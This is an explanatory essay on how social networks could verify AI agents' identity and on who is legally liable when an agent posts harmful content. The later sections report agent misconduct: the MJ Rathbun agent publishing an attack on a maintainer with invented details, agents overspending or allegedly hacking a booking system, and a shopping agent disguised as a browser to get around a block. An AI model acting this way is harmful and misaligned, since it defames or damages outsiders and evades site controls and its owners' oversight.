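Browsers and bots name themselves when they ask a website for a page, but the name is only a line of text that anyone can copy. The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, wants bots to prove the name with a digital signature.

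Under the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a bot signs each request with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. DKIM signs emails the same way. The operator publishes its public keys in a directory at a fixed address on its own website. Each request includes a Signature-Agent header with the directory's location, so the receiving site can fetch the key and check the signature.

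A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which operators state who they are, what their bot is for and how many requests to expect. Both drafts may change. The main one replaced an individual draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, which they last revised in August.

A valid signature shows which operator vouches for the request. For the bookshop's posts, that would be the agent service, and the network would learn nothing about the owner or her instructions. The basic signature covers the receiving site's address but not necessarily the text of the post. A network that wanted evidence of what the agent wrote would also have to require a signature over the content.

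### Proof of a person without a name

Instead of identifying agents, a network could ask people to prove that they are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The person then keeps the credential on their phone.

When she joins a network, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone also creates a permanent pseudonym for that network, different from the one she has on any other. The network can therefore limit her to one account, or ban her, without learning her name. Even if the network and the issuer compare records, they cannot link the pseudonym to her.

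Like X's liveness check, the credential does not stop its holder from handing the account to an agent afterwards. Its main effect is to limit how many accounts one person can open. Someone who wants 20 accounts on a network that allows one each needs 20 people willing to lend their credentials. The agent service in week three would meet this limit, since 20 real shopkeepers own its 20 accounts.

South and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas, so that a space reserved for humans could still admit an agent authorized by a verified person. This would keep the space open to disabled people and others who rely on an assistant. But the rival bookseller could not sue a pseudonym, so only the network could use the credential to hold the person to account.

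### Proof of what the agent is running

A signature shows that someone used the right key, but not who used it or what software they were running. Two recent schemes try to provide this missing information.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines three checks. The owner's face must match a stored template before the agent performs sensitive operations. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, records the agent's owner and a fingerprint of its program. The agent then produces a zero-knowledge proof that it is running the registered program, that the owner passed the face check, and that the model's answers came from the model company's server.

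Generating the proofs for the face check, the configuration and one conversational turn took about 86 seconds on a laptop. Checking each proof took less than a tenth of a second. Each further turn made the proof about 250 kilobytes larger, because the proof contains the whole history, so a chain of 400 turns would reach about 100 megabytes. That may be acceptable for the paper's example, an agent that buys laptops for a company. The method suits a posting agent badly, even apart from the proof size, because the owner would have to show her face before each post and could simply read the post then.

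The ABCD framework, by Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, records four things about an agent:

- **Algorithm:** a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers.
- **Behaviour:** measurements such as response time and how often it refuses requests.
- **Cryptographic identity:** its keys and identifier.
- **Delegation:** its owner, its permissions and their expiry date.

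If the measured behaviour differs too much from the declared values, the system warns the owner that somebody may have swapped the model. In the paper's example, a trading bot that normally responds in 200 milliseconds suddenly takes 280, so its owner, Alice, withdraws its permission. A $50,000 trade is already under way, but any trade above $10,000 has to wait about 13 minutes, so her withdrawal takes effect before the trade goes through.

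The waiting period is the part most worth adopting for social media. A network could hold an agent's post for ten minutes if the post named a person or business, and let the agent's owner cancel it. Response times would not help detect a false allegation from an unaltered model.

Ramil and colleagues admit that their system can establish who is liable but cannot make that person pay, except from money locked up in advance. If the owner uses a pseudonym, the system establishes only which key is liable.

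### One signed post, from key to complaint

Suppose that the agent service, the network and an identity provider had all adopted these ideas before week two. The false post about the rival would then leave the following trail:

1. **Grant.** The bookshop owner signs in and gives the agent permission to post, share and reply for 30 days. The provider has a working email address for her.
2. **Key.** The service creates a key pair for the agent, keeps the private key on its servers and publishes the public one on its website.
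3. **Post.** The agent decides to share the allegation. The service's software signs the request, including the content, and attaches the grant.
4. **Verification.** The network fetches the public key and checks the signature. It also checks that the grant covers sharing, has not expired and still stands. Everything is in order, so the post appears.
5. **Record.** The network stores the agent's number with the post and shows readers that an AI agent runs the account for the bookshop.
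6. **Complaint.** The rival reports the post. The network looks up the number and sends the complaint to both the service and the owner, through the identity provider.
7. **Response.** The service finds the session in its logs and pauses the agent. The owner deletes the post and narrows or withdraws the grant.

Verification did not stop the post, because the signature was genuine and the agent had permission to share. It does help when someone complains, since the complaint reaches the owner even if her agent handles the shop's inbox. The trail also helps to settle later disputes by showing that the owner authorised the agent but did not type the post herself.

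The trail ends if another account copies the text into a new post, because the copy carries the copier's signature or none.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an unsigned agent to a customer account at a model company. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, for instance a made-up reference number in a message. It then asks model companies to search their logs from a narrow window of time for the phrase. The companies run the search internally, and a match identifies the customer account that sent the text to the model.

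The researchers motivate this with a 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed that one of its test agents was behaving abnormally. Neither company knew everything that had happened until the two investigations were linked. In the bookshop's case, the search would lead to the laboratory's customer, the agent service, which would then have to identify the shop. The method cannot identify an owner who runs the model on private hardware.

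### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has answered all four questions for about two decades without cryptography. The English edition's bot policy requires anyone who wants to run a bot to describe its task publicly and get approval from the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers that usually asks for a short trial first. A new kind of task needs new approval. The bot edits from its own account, which is marked so that other editors can filter its edits. Its user page must identify the operator, who is responsible for everything the bot does and must respond to complaints and repair any damage. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions.

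The operator can use a Wikipedia username with a history instead of a legal name, because the community mainly wants someone who replies and has a reputation to lose. This suggests that schemes for identifying operators need not start with a passport.

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors found that an AI agent was running an account called TomWikiAssist and had created articles without approval. The agent acknowledged being an AI when asked, and an administrator blocked it as an unapproved bot. It then published blog posts objecting to the block. The lack of approval was sufficient grounds for the block, regardless of the articles' quality or the agent's openness about being an AI. The same month, English Wikipedia banned using language models to write articles, with narrow exceptions, so a similar agent would probably not get approval now.

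Prior approval works on Wikipedia because the site has only a few hundred approved bots and their tasks are narrow. Reviewing Moltbook's roughly 200,000 claimed agents for half an hour each would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full-time for a year. An agent with an open-ended goal also has no fixed task to review. Wikipedia's other two requirements, a marked account and an operator who must reply, would be much easier to apply to a social network.

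### Few agents identify themselves

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a February 2026 survey of 30 prominent agents, found little disclosure. For 21 of the agents, it found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. Only seven published both a stable name for their web requests and the internet addresses the requests came from, which a site needs to verify the name. ChatGPT's agent was unusual in signing its requests cryptographically. The survey relied heavily on public documentation, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their makers have written down. It also covers well-known products, which probably behave better than agents set up by hobbyists.

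The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a paper about agent identity and authorisation. The paper focuses on agents that companies run inside their own systems. This is a sensible place to start because a company can register its own agents, but agents that write to strangers are a harder problem.

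### Amazon and Perplexity

An agent that identifies itself can be easier to block, and identification is part of a lawsuit that Amazon filed in November 2025 against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can shop on Amazon from a customer's own account. Amazon alleged that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity had changed the software to get around a block. Amazon sued under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers.

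Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and has the customer's permissions, so it needs no separate identity. The company also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business, because an agent doesn't look at adverts.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. The judge found that the agent probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court put the order on hold within days.

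If that distinction survives, a signed grant would prove what the user allowed, but the site could still refuse the agent. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, a law firm's guide by Melcher, Culp and Harned, advises developers to identify their agents openly and respect the site's rules, but warns that platforms may object even when the user has given permission.

Perplexity's argument is strongest on incentives. A network that can recognise every agent can ban all of them, or only its competitors' agents, and developers who expect this will keep their agents disguised. Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024 that services still admit agents without IDs, perhaps while limiting how much those agents can do. It seems at least as important that services promise not to block agents merely for identifying themselves. The bookshop's agent would have less trouble than Comet if it posted through an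 interface the network provides for such tools.

### The main objections

#### Anonymity

Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that tying agents to people could expose those people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. The usual reply is to show readers only a number and have an intermediary reveal the name when a court requires it. The European Commission wants agents to disclose whom they act for, which is more than complaints require.

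Sealing lowers the risk but does not remove it. The 2024 paper points out that hackers could steal the database linking IDs to users and that an overreaching government could demand it. Personhood credentials avoid such a database, but then a victim has no one to sue. No design can let every deserving victim find an agent's owner while keeping every hostile government from doing so. It therefore makes sense to require less identification in some cases than in others. A shop already trades under its own name, so registering it gives up almost no privacy, while someone whose agent discusses an illness could register a pseudonym and an address that forwards complaints.

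#### Stolen and rented credentials

Keys can leak, as Moltbook's did, and a thief with a signing key could sign a scam in someone else's name. Short expiry times, such as 24 hours, help only if the thief can't use the key to get a new token. Binding Agent ID's face check is a stronger defence but much less convenient.

Renting out an ID is harder to prevent because the owner cooperates. Chan and colleagues reply that people may hesitate to lend an ID when the borrower can ruin its reputation. That risk will deter a shopkeeper more than someone who needs the money and never uses the network. Limiting each person to one credential would at least make large operations expensive.

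Owners whose keys are stolen also need protection from false accusations. Chan and colleagues warn that relying heavily on IDs could lead to such accusations against people who lack the means to contest them, and say that an ID should not be the only evidence. A valid signature should start an inquiry in which the owner can answer that somebody stole the key.

#### Agents that opt out

Someone who runs an open-source agent with a downloaded model can leave out the signature. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that such models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that developers can't control how people modify them. Requiring developers to build in an ID would therefore fail to identify the operators who most want to hide.

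Chan and colleagues reply that services can require the ID, such as a phone company that won't connect an agent's calls without one. To avoid shutting out honest hobbyists, they suggest a free, automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites their security certificates.

Refusing unsigned agents works where a service has a separate access point for software. On a social network, an unsigned agent can pose as a person, so the network would also have to check every human user to catch the agents that opt out. That burden seems too great for reading and posting in general, but it may be reasonable before an account can advertise or send messages to thousands of strangers.

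#### People without papers

About 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank. Many others have documents that a foreign platform won't accept. If a network required a government credential, these people could lose the ability to post there because of a problem that agents caused.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, which might accept different kinds of evidence, but each extra issuer weakens the limit on accounts. If a network accepts five issuers and each gives one credential per person, someone can open five accounts. For most purposes that is a good trade-off, because a limit of five is still a serious obstacle to someone who wants 5,000. The rules for agents can be looser still. An agent's owner could show that she is reachable by answering a message, as a Wikipedia operator does, without presenting a document.

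#### Who may revoke an identity

An owner must be able to withdraw an agent's permission at any time. The ABCD framework and the proposal by South and colleagues both provide for this. The service that runs the agent also needs an emergency stop, because the owner may be asleep. It is much less obvious what the identity provider, the network and the state should be able to do.

Losing an identity does more harm when more services depend on it. If the network blocks the bookshop's agent, the owner loses one channel, but if the identity provider cancels her sign-in, she may lose her email, her shop's accounts and every agent at once, possibly because a competitor filed false reports. A network should therefore decide only about its own service. An issuer should revoke a credential when somebody has stolen it or obtained it by fraud, not because it dislikes what an agent posted. A person who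 loses a personhood credential also needs a way to appeal to someone other than the issuer, since the one-per-person rule may prevent her from getting another.

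## Liability for a post that nobody ordered

The rival bookseller could use a record of who runs an agent to identify that person. To get compensation, the rival would also need a legal claim against them, and most claims over harmful speech require that somebody was at fault. A case from February 2026 shows how hard it is to prove fault when an agent apparently wrote and published the post by itself.

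### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month. The fullest account of the case is his own *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of four blog posts.

- **10 February:** An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered matplotlib a change to make some of its code faster. Shambaugh turned it down because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. He had also written up this task to give beginners some practice.
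- **11 February:** The agent published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own website, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It linked to the post from the matplotlib discussion, as Willison noted the next day.
- **By 13 February:** The agent had published a second post about the dispute and then an apology, but the attack stayed online.
- **About 17 February:** The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously. The agent had kept running for six days after the attack.
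- **By 21 February:** The agent's profile announced that it would stop all activity. Its owner was deleting the machines it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026).

The agent had looked up Shambaugh's past code and personal information to argue that he was a hypocrite. Its post accused him of prejudice, claimed he felt threatened by AI and described his motive as "insecurity, plain and simple". It also presented invented details as facts.

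The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the case that included quotes an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. It retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh thought this was how accountability should work, because readers knew whom to blame. Nobody had yet taken responsibility for the agent's post.

### How the deployer ran the agent

The anonymous deployer called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the deployer's personal data. The deployer told it to schedule its own work and blog often, so they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. They switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

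Most of the deployer's messages were a few words long. When the agent reported that somebody had mentioned it or commented on its code, the deployer usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. After the agent reported the criticism that followed, the deployer told it to "act more professional". One line of the deployer's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say". A lawyer would ask about that line, although the context suggests a missing "not".

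The agent's personality file, written in plain English, called it a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It told the agent not to be offensive or leak private information, then added "Everything else is fair game". Shambaugh was struck that the file was so ordinary and used none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The file also invited the agent to edit it, and the deployer did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared.

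Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the deployer ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His main evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. This is good evidence that software ran the account, but it can't rule out that someone typed an instruction during the eighth hour. The deployer's statement is also impossible to check.

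The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026) argues that AI safety researchers have an incentive to find evidence of machine autonomy because it brings attention and funding. That is a reason to examine such claims closely, though Shambaugh is an engineer who was the target of the post. He thinks the precise degree of autonomy matters little to the public, but it matters a great deal in court. A deployer who ordered the attack would be responsible for its words like any other author. It is less clear who is liable if the deployer told the truth and did not order it.

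### Defamation

In the United States, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant was at fault in publishing a false and damaging statement of fact to someone else. A private person must prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

The claim against the deployer would probably fail because the post contained no damaging false statement of fact. Calling a man insecure expresses an opinion about his motives. Shambaugh called the post "defamatory" in February, but told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he did not think it was libellous. He said that parts of it were untrue but not seriously damaging.

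If the agent had accused Shambaugh of stealing code, the case would depend on fault. The deployer would probably win if Shambaugh were a public figure, because a person who never read a statement can't have doubted it. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, suggested that he had become one by blogging and giving interviews about the dispute. But he did that after the attack, and the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that people accused of defamation cannot create their own defence by making the claimant famous, so he would have a good chance of being treated as a private person. "You respond, dont ask me" would then be strong evidence of negligence.

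Section 230 would probably not protect the deployer. It covers users as well as platforms, but only for information from another person or entity, and the agent is neither. The companies that supplied the models might count as other providers of the information. Even so, the deployer set up the agent and told it to blog, so a court could easily find the deployer at least partly responsible for the post.

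#### What courts have decided about AI speech

Courts have mostly dealt with chatbots, which answer one person, and with claims against developers rather than deployers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not proved fault, and that he had no damages to recover.

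These grounds would be weaker in a case about a public post. The journalist had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and within 90 minutes he established that the answer was false. Strangers who read an agent's blog may see no warning. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. According to Haynes Boone's guide *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters had no testimony, documents or expert report showing that OpenAI was negligent. In the matplotlib case, the deployer voluntarily published much of that kind of evidence.

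A Delaware judge let a similar claim against Google continue in July 2026. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. He also alleges that Google deliberately biased the chatbot against him, a theory he got from the chatbot itself. The judge found this allegation sensational but would not dismiss it before the parties had exchanged evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck's theory illustrates how much it helps a claimant to find a human intention behind a machine's words.

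A Munich court held in June 2026 that Google can be directly liable for false answers in AI Overview, its feature that generates answers to searches. Google planned to appeal, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT. Google provides these answers itself, so the ruling gives little guidance on whether a hobbyist is liable for what an agent posts using somebody else's model.

Canadian courts might take a broader view of deployers' liability. *When AI Speaks for Itself*, an analysis by the law firm Bennett Jones, suggests that the courts could hold a person liable for helping an AI tool defame someone, either by giving it certain goals or by leaving out safeguards. The matplotlib deployer arguably did both.

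### Once the deployer knew about the post

American courts generally judge fault as of the time of publication. Discovering later that a post is false does not make the original publication malicious, so the deployer's best defence would still hold after they read the attack.

An older rule could create liability for what happened next. Under this rule, a person who controls a wall becomes a publisher of the words on it by choosing to leave them there. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court held that the owners of a bar could be liable for an insulting message somebody had written about a woman on its wall if they learned of it and failed to remove it within a reasonable time. English judges had reasoned similarly in *Byrne v. Deane* (1937), about a notice on a golf club's wall.

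This rule fits an agent's website quite well. The deployer had access to the site, had heard from the agent that people objected, and left the attack online while the agent kept working, without ever explaining why. They may not have read the post at that point, though that became less likely as the story spread. An American court might also hesitate to extend a rule about walls to web pages, and the post would still have to be defamatory.

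Shambaugh's requests would limit any such claim. He asked the deployer to shut down the agent, but asked GitHub, the code-sharing site where it worked, to keep the agent's account as a public record. He could hardly demand compensation for the time that part of the evidence stayed online at his request.

A deployer who has seen an agent attack one maintainer can no longer claim to be surprised by a second attack. If the deployer restarted the agent with the same instructions, the next victim would have a much better case.

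### Negligent supervision

A negligence claim would concern how the deployer ran the agent, not what they knew about what it posted. The claimant must prove that the deployer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of damage that the law compensates.

The lack of care would be fairly easy to prove. The deployer gave an agent with a combative personality a public website, let it rewrite its own instructions and told it not to ask before replying. They also isolated it to protect their own data, which suggests they saw some risk in letting it run freely. AB 316 would also stop a defendant in California from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

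The claim would probably fail on duty and damage. Shambaugh has reported no physical injury or financial loss, and he told Weiss that the post itself had not bothered him. Even a victim who lost a job over such a post would have difficulty, because American courts usually treat harm to reputation as a matter for defamation law, so that claimants cannot avoid its protections for speech by relabelling their claims.

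A negligence claim has succeeded when the victim was a customer who relied on a chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada owed the passenger a duty of care because it was selling him a ticket. The deployer of the matplotlib agent had no such relationship with Shambaugh.

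*The bot that bit back* (2026), by legal scholars at the Berlin research institute HIIG, separates responsibility for a harmful statement from responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce one. It suggests that the second kind may suit cases where no human decided what the agent would write. Negligence is the closest that existing law comes to this second kind, but it covers personal injury much better than damage to reputation.

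### Agency law and employers' responsibility

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Applying this rule to AI agents would remove the need to prove that the deployer was at fault, but the rule only transfers liability that the employee already has. An AI agent can't owe damages or be at fault in the legal sense, so it has no liability to transfer.

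The term "AI agent" is misleading in law, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A deployer also can't ratify the agent's post (become bound by it by approving it afterwards), because ratification requires another person to have acted on the deployer's behalf.

A federal appeals court took a similar view in August 2026, when it rejected the order that had barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit called the software "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", Techdirt reported, and therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had gained access to Amazon's computers. The case concerned a hacking law, so it doesn't settle who publishes an agent's words. The reasoning still supports treating the person who sets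 an agent a task as the one who acts, though that is easier when the user asked for a purchase than when the agent starts an argument on its own.

A deployer has more control over an agent than any employer has over an employee. MJ Rathbun's deployer could edit the agent's personality file, withdraw its access or delete the machine, and eventually deleted it. A comment from MJ Rathbun's account argued against holding deployers responsible in the way that employers are, claiming that a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate while a deployer can only add a note to the agent's instructions.

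Lawmakers could make the agent a legal person, or at least give it a company of its own. In July 2026, Delaware officials announced a plan for a corporate form called the AIC for firms that run autonomously, Claims Journal reported. A victim could then sue the company, but could collect damages only if it had assets. A deployer could avoid paying by using a company that had none.

### Product liability

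Product liability applies to whoever made or sold a defective product, and its strict form doesn't require fault. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, compares a developer's disclaimer to a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail, and argues that a warning would not be a complete defence. He also cites a May 2025 Florida ruling that let a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI continue. The plaintiffs argued that defects in the software's design exposed users, especially children, to harm.

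Shambaugh would have trouble identifying the defective product. OpenClaw's developers gave their software away, and the personality file in the attack differed from their default. The model companies are a more obvious target, but the deployer rotated between models from several of them. Deleting the machines may have destroyed the only record of which model wrote the post. The companies may still have logs, but Shambaugh would first have to persuade a court to order a search.

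American product liability law is also hard to apply to the kind of harm a post causes. It mainly covers injury to people and property, and courts are wary of applying it to words, partly because of the First Amendment.

#### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to sue software companies. It covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

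Several provisions seem well suited to a case like this one. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release, which could include an agent that edits its own instructions. A company that supplies a defective component, such as a model, can be liable along with the maker of the finished product.

A claim for harm to reputation would nevertheless fail, because the directive compensates people only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A victim whose doctor diagnosed depression after an agent's attack might have a claim, but one who only lost clients would not. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity, which could rule out a claim against the developers of OpenClaw.

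The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault in other claims, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims over reputation therefore depend on each country's law.

### What Moltbook's terms can and cannot do

Platforms try to assign responsibility by contract. Before Meta bought Moltbook, the site had five short rules, under which agents were responsible for what they posted and owners were expected to monitor and manage them. Making agents responsible had little legal meaning, since nobody can sue an agent or collect money from it.

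Meta replaced Moltbook's terms within days of buying the site in March 2026. The new terms deny agents any legal standing and make each user "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do, as Shapiro (2026) reports in *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. They also require users to be at least 13 or have a parent's consent, and warn that AI-generated content may be unreliable.

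The clause can help Meta in a dispute with a user. If a victim sues Meta over an agent's post, Meta can point to the user's promise. The clause also gives Meta a contractual reason to close the account of a user who blames the agent. But a contract binds only the parties to it. The person an agent attacks may never have visited Moltbook, so the terms can't take away any legal right that person has to sue Meta. Meta's protection from such lawsuits comes from Section 230 and the European safe harbour.

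The clause also doesn't give the victim a claim against the user. The user promises Meta to be "solely responsible", and normally only Meta can enforce that promise. A victim could cite the clause as evidence that the user knew they were expected to take responsibility for the agent, but would still have to prove defamation or some other wrong.

The word "solely" is also too strong. If a model company or the platform contributed to the harm, a court can hold it responsible whatever the user signed. For a teenager running an agent as a hobby, the clause may mostly discourage a complaint against Meta.

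The matplotlib attack appeared on a website hosted on GitHub, not on Moltbook, although the deployer recalled that the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. GitHub's terms already make the human who sets up an automated account responsible for its actions, but Shambaugh would have needed court orders to GitHub and then to an email provider to find out whom to sue.

### Week two at the bookshop

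The agent's false claim that the rival shop sells pirated copies is more serious than anything in the attack on Shambaugh, because it is a claim of fact and could drive away customers. The rival also knows where to find both the bookshop owner and the agent service.

In the United States, the rival's main obstacle is that the agent only shared the allegation. Section 230 protects users who pass on somebody else's words, and in *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022) the New Hampshire Supreme Court applied it to people who had retweeted a defamatory post. If the agent made an ordinary repost, neither the owner nor the service would probably be liable, even if they ignored the rival's complaint. The rival could sue the original author instead.

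The result changes if the agent added an accusation of its own, such as that the rival's latest bestseller was a fake. The rival is a private business, so it would usually have to prove only negligence. Its claim would be stronger against the service than against the owner. The service built an agent that could publish accusations about named businesses without anyone checking them, when it could have blocked such posts or held them for approval. The owner never asked for such posts, and it would be harsh to call her careless for trusting a commercial product before anything had gone wrong.

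That changes when the rival complains. The owner can delete the post in a minute, and the service can pause the agent. If either leaves the accusation online without checking it, a court could treat them like the owners of the Californian bar.

English law is tougher on both of them. Someone who repeats a defamatory allegation is generally as liable as the person who first made it, whether or not they knew it was false. A person who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher has a defence if they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect they were helping to publish a defamatory statement. It is unclear whether someone who leaves every decision to an agent counts as an editor. Either way, the defence would be hard to rely on once the complaint arrived. If the rival is a company, it must also show that the post caused or was likely to cause serious financial loss, which may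 be difficult if few customers saw it.

The other routes to liability add little. Negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial losses such as the rival's lost sales, and the European product liability directive doesn't cover them. The law that makes employers responsible for what their employees do doesn't apply to the AI agent.

Agency law may matter in another way, because the owner and the service are both legal persons. American law can hold a business liable for defamation by a representative who appears to speak for it. If the service carelessly published the accusation in the bookshop's name, the rival could argue that the owner is liable for the service's mistake, even though she did nothing wrong.

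The contract between the owner and the service would then decide which of them pays. If the service's terms resemble Moltbook's, the owner may have accepted sole responsibility for an agent she cannot inspect. Those terms bind the owner but not the rival, who can still sue the service. In England, though, the owner could ask a court to disregard a standard clause that unreasonably excludes the service's liability for its own negligence, and an owner who could neither see nor change how the agent chose its posts would have a good argument.

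## Arguments for placing the duties on each party

Under current law, the rival bookseller's chances depend mostly on what somebody knew about one post. Lawmakers could avoid this by deciding in advance who must prevent such posts and who pays for them, as spam law does by making the promoted business honour opt-outs. But they would need a reason to choose one party over another. Several people and companies contribute to what an agent does, and each may bear some of the responsibility, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls the "many hands problem".

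### Five principles

Writers on AI liability mostly rely on five principles, which favour different parties in week two of the bookshop example:

| Principle | Who should have the duty | Week two at the bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Whoever can change what the agent does | The service, since the owner can only edit her instructions or disconnect the agent |
| Knowledge | Whoever can foresee or notice the harm | The service, and the owner once the rival complains |
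| Benefit | Whoever gains from the agent's activity | The owner, who gains customers, and the service, which earns fees |
| Cheapest prevention | Whoever can avert harm at the lowest cost | Depends on what each precaution costs |
| Ability to pay | Whoever can compensate victims or insure against claims | The network and the laboratory |

The most familiar arguments for placing duties on a party rest on its control and knowledge. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that liability in tort law, the law of compensation for harm, has depended on how much control the user had over an AI's output and what the developer could foresee. It argues that agents undermine both tests.

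The principle of cheapest prevention comes from the economic analysis of accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the economist Steven Shavell's view that liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm at the least cost. If several parties can each reduce the harm, any of them that faces no liability will spend too little on prevention. The principle can therefore justify placing duties on more than one party.

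One argument for placing duties on a party is its ability to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, quotes a judge in *Escola*, a 1944 California case, who reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. Ability to pay is a poor reason for choosing a party, because it would make a laboratory pay for every agent that used its model, however careful the laboratory had been. It is a better reason to require insurance from whichever party the other principles select.

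### People who chose the agent and people who did not

The principles lead to different answers depending on who was harmed. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) separates people who chose to rely on an agent from outsiders who had no say. People who choose an agent can check its work, use it less or switch to a better one. Bearing their own losses would give them a reason to do these things, provided the developer had told them enough to judge the risk.

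Two incidents from 2026 illustrate the difference between harm to an agent's user and harm to someone else. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case, reported by the *New York Times*, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He couldn't pay, and ended up spending almost 4,000 euros to attend. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Heyneman could have used a more limited agent, but the person who lost a place in the class could have done nothing to prevent it.

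Leaving outsiders to bear the loss doesn't prevent harm, because people can't avoid an agent they don't know about. Herbosch would therefore let outsiders claim against both the developer and the deployer. The developer would normally be strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. The deployer's duty of care would be greater the more the developer had told them about the agent's limits.

This distinction matters a lot for agents that post, because most of their victims are outsiders. Scott Shambaugh didn't choose MJ Rathbun, and the rival bookseller may never have heard of the service. Under Herbosch's scheme, the service would owe the rival compensation, while the owner, who knows little about how the agent works, would owe less or nothing.

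Herbosch also warns that making companies pay for every loss could lead to fewer agents that benefit people who don't pay for them, as safer cars and new medicines do. Insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the cost instead. Herbosch's concern is weaker for an agent that advertises books, since most of the benefit goes to the shop.

### The developer

Yao, a Stanford researcher, makes a detailed case for developers' liability, and applies it to the attack on Shambaugh. The core of it is:

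1. A person who gives an agent a goal decides what it should achieve, but the agent decides how.
2. Someone who hires a contractor to deliver a result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods.
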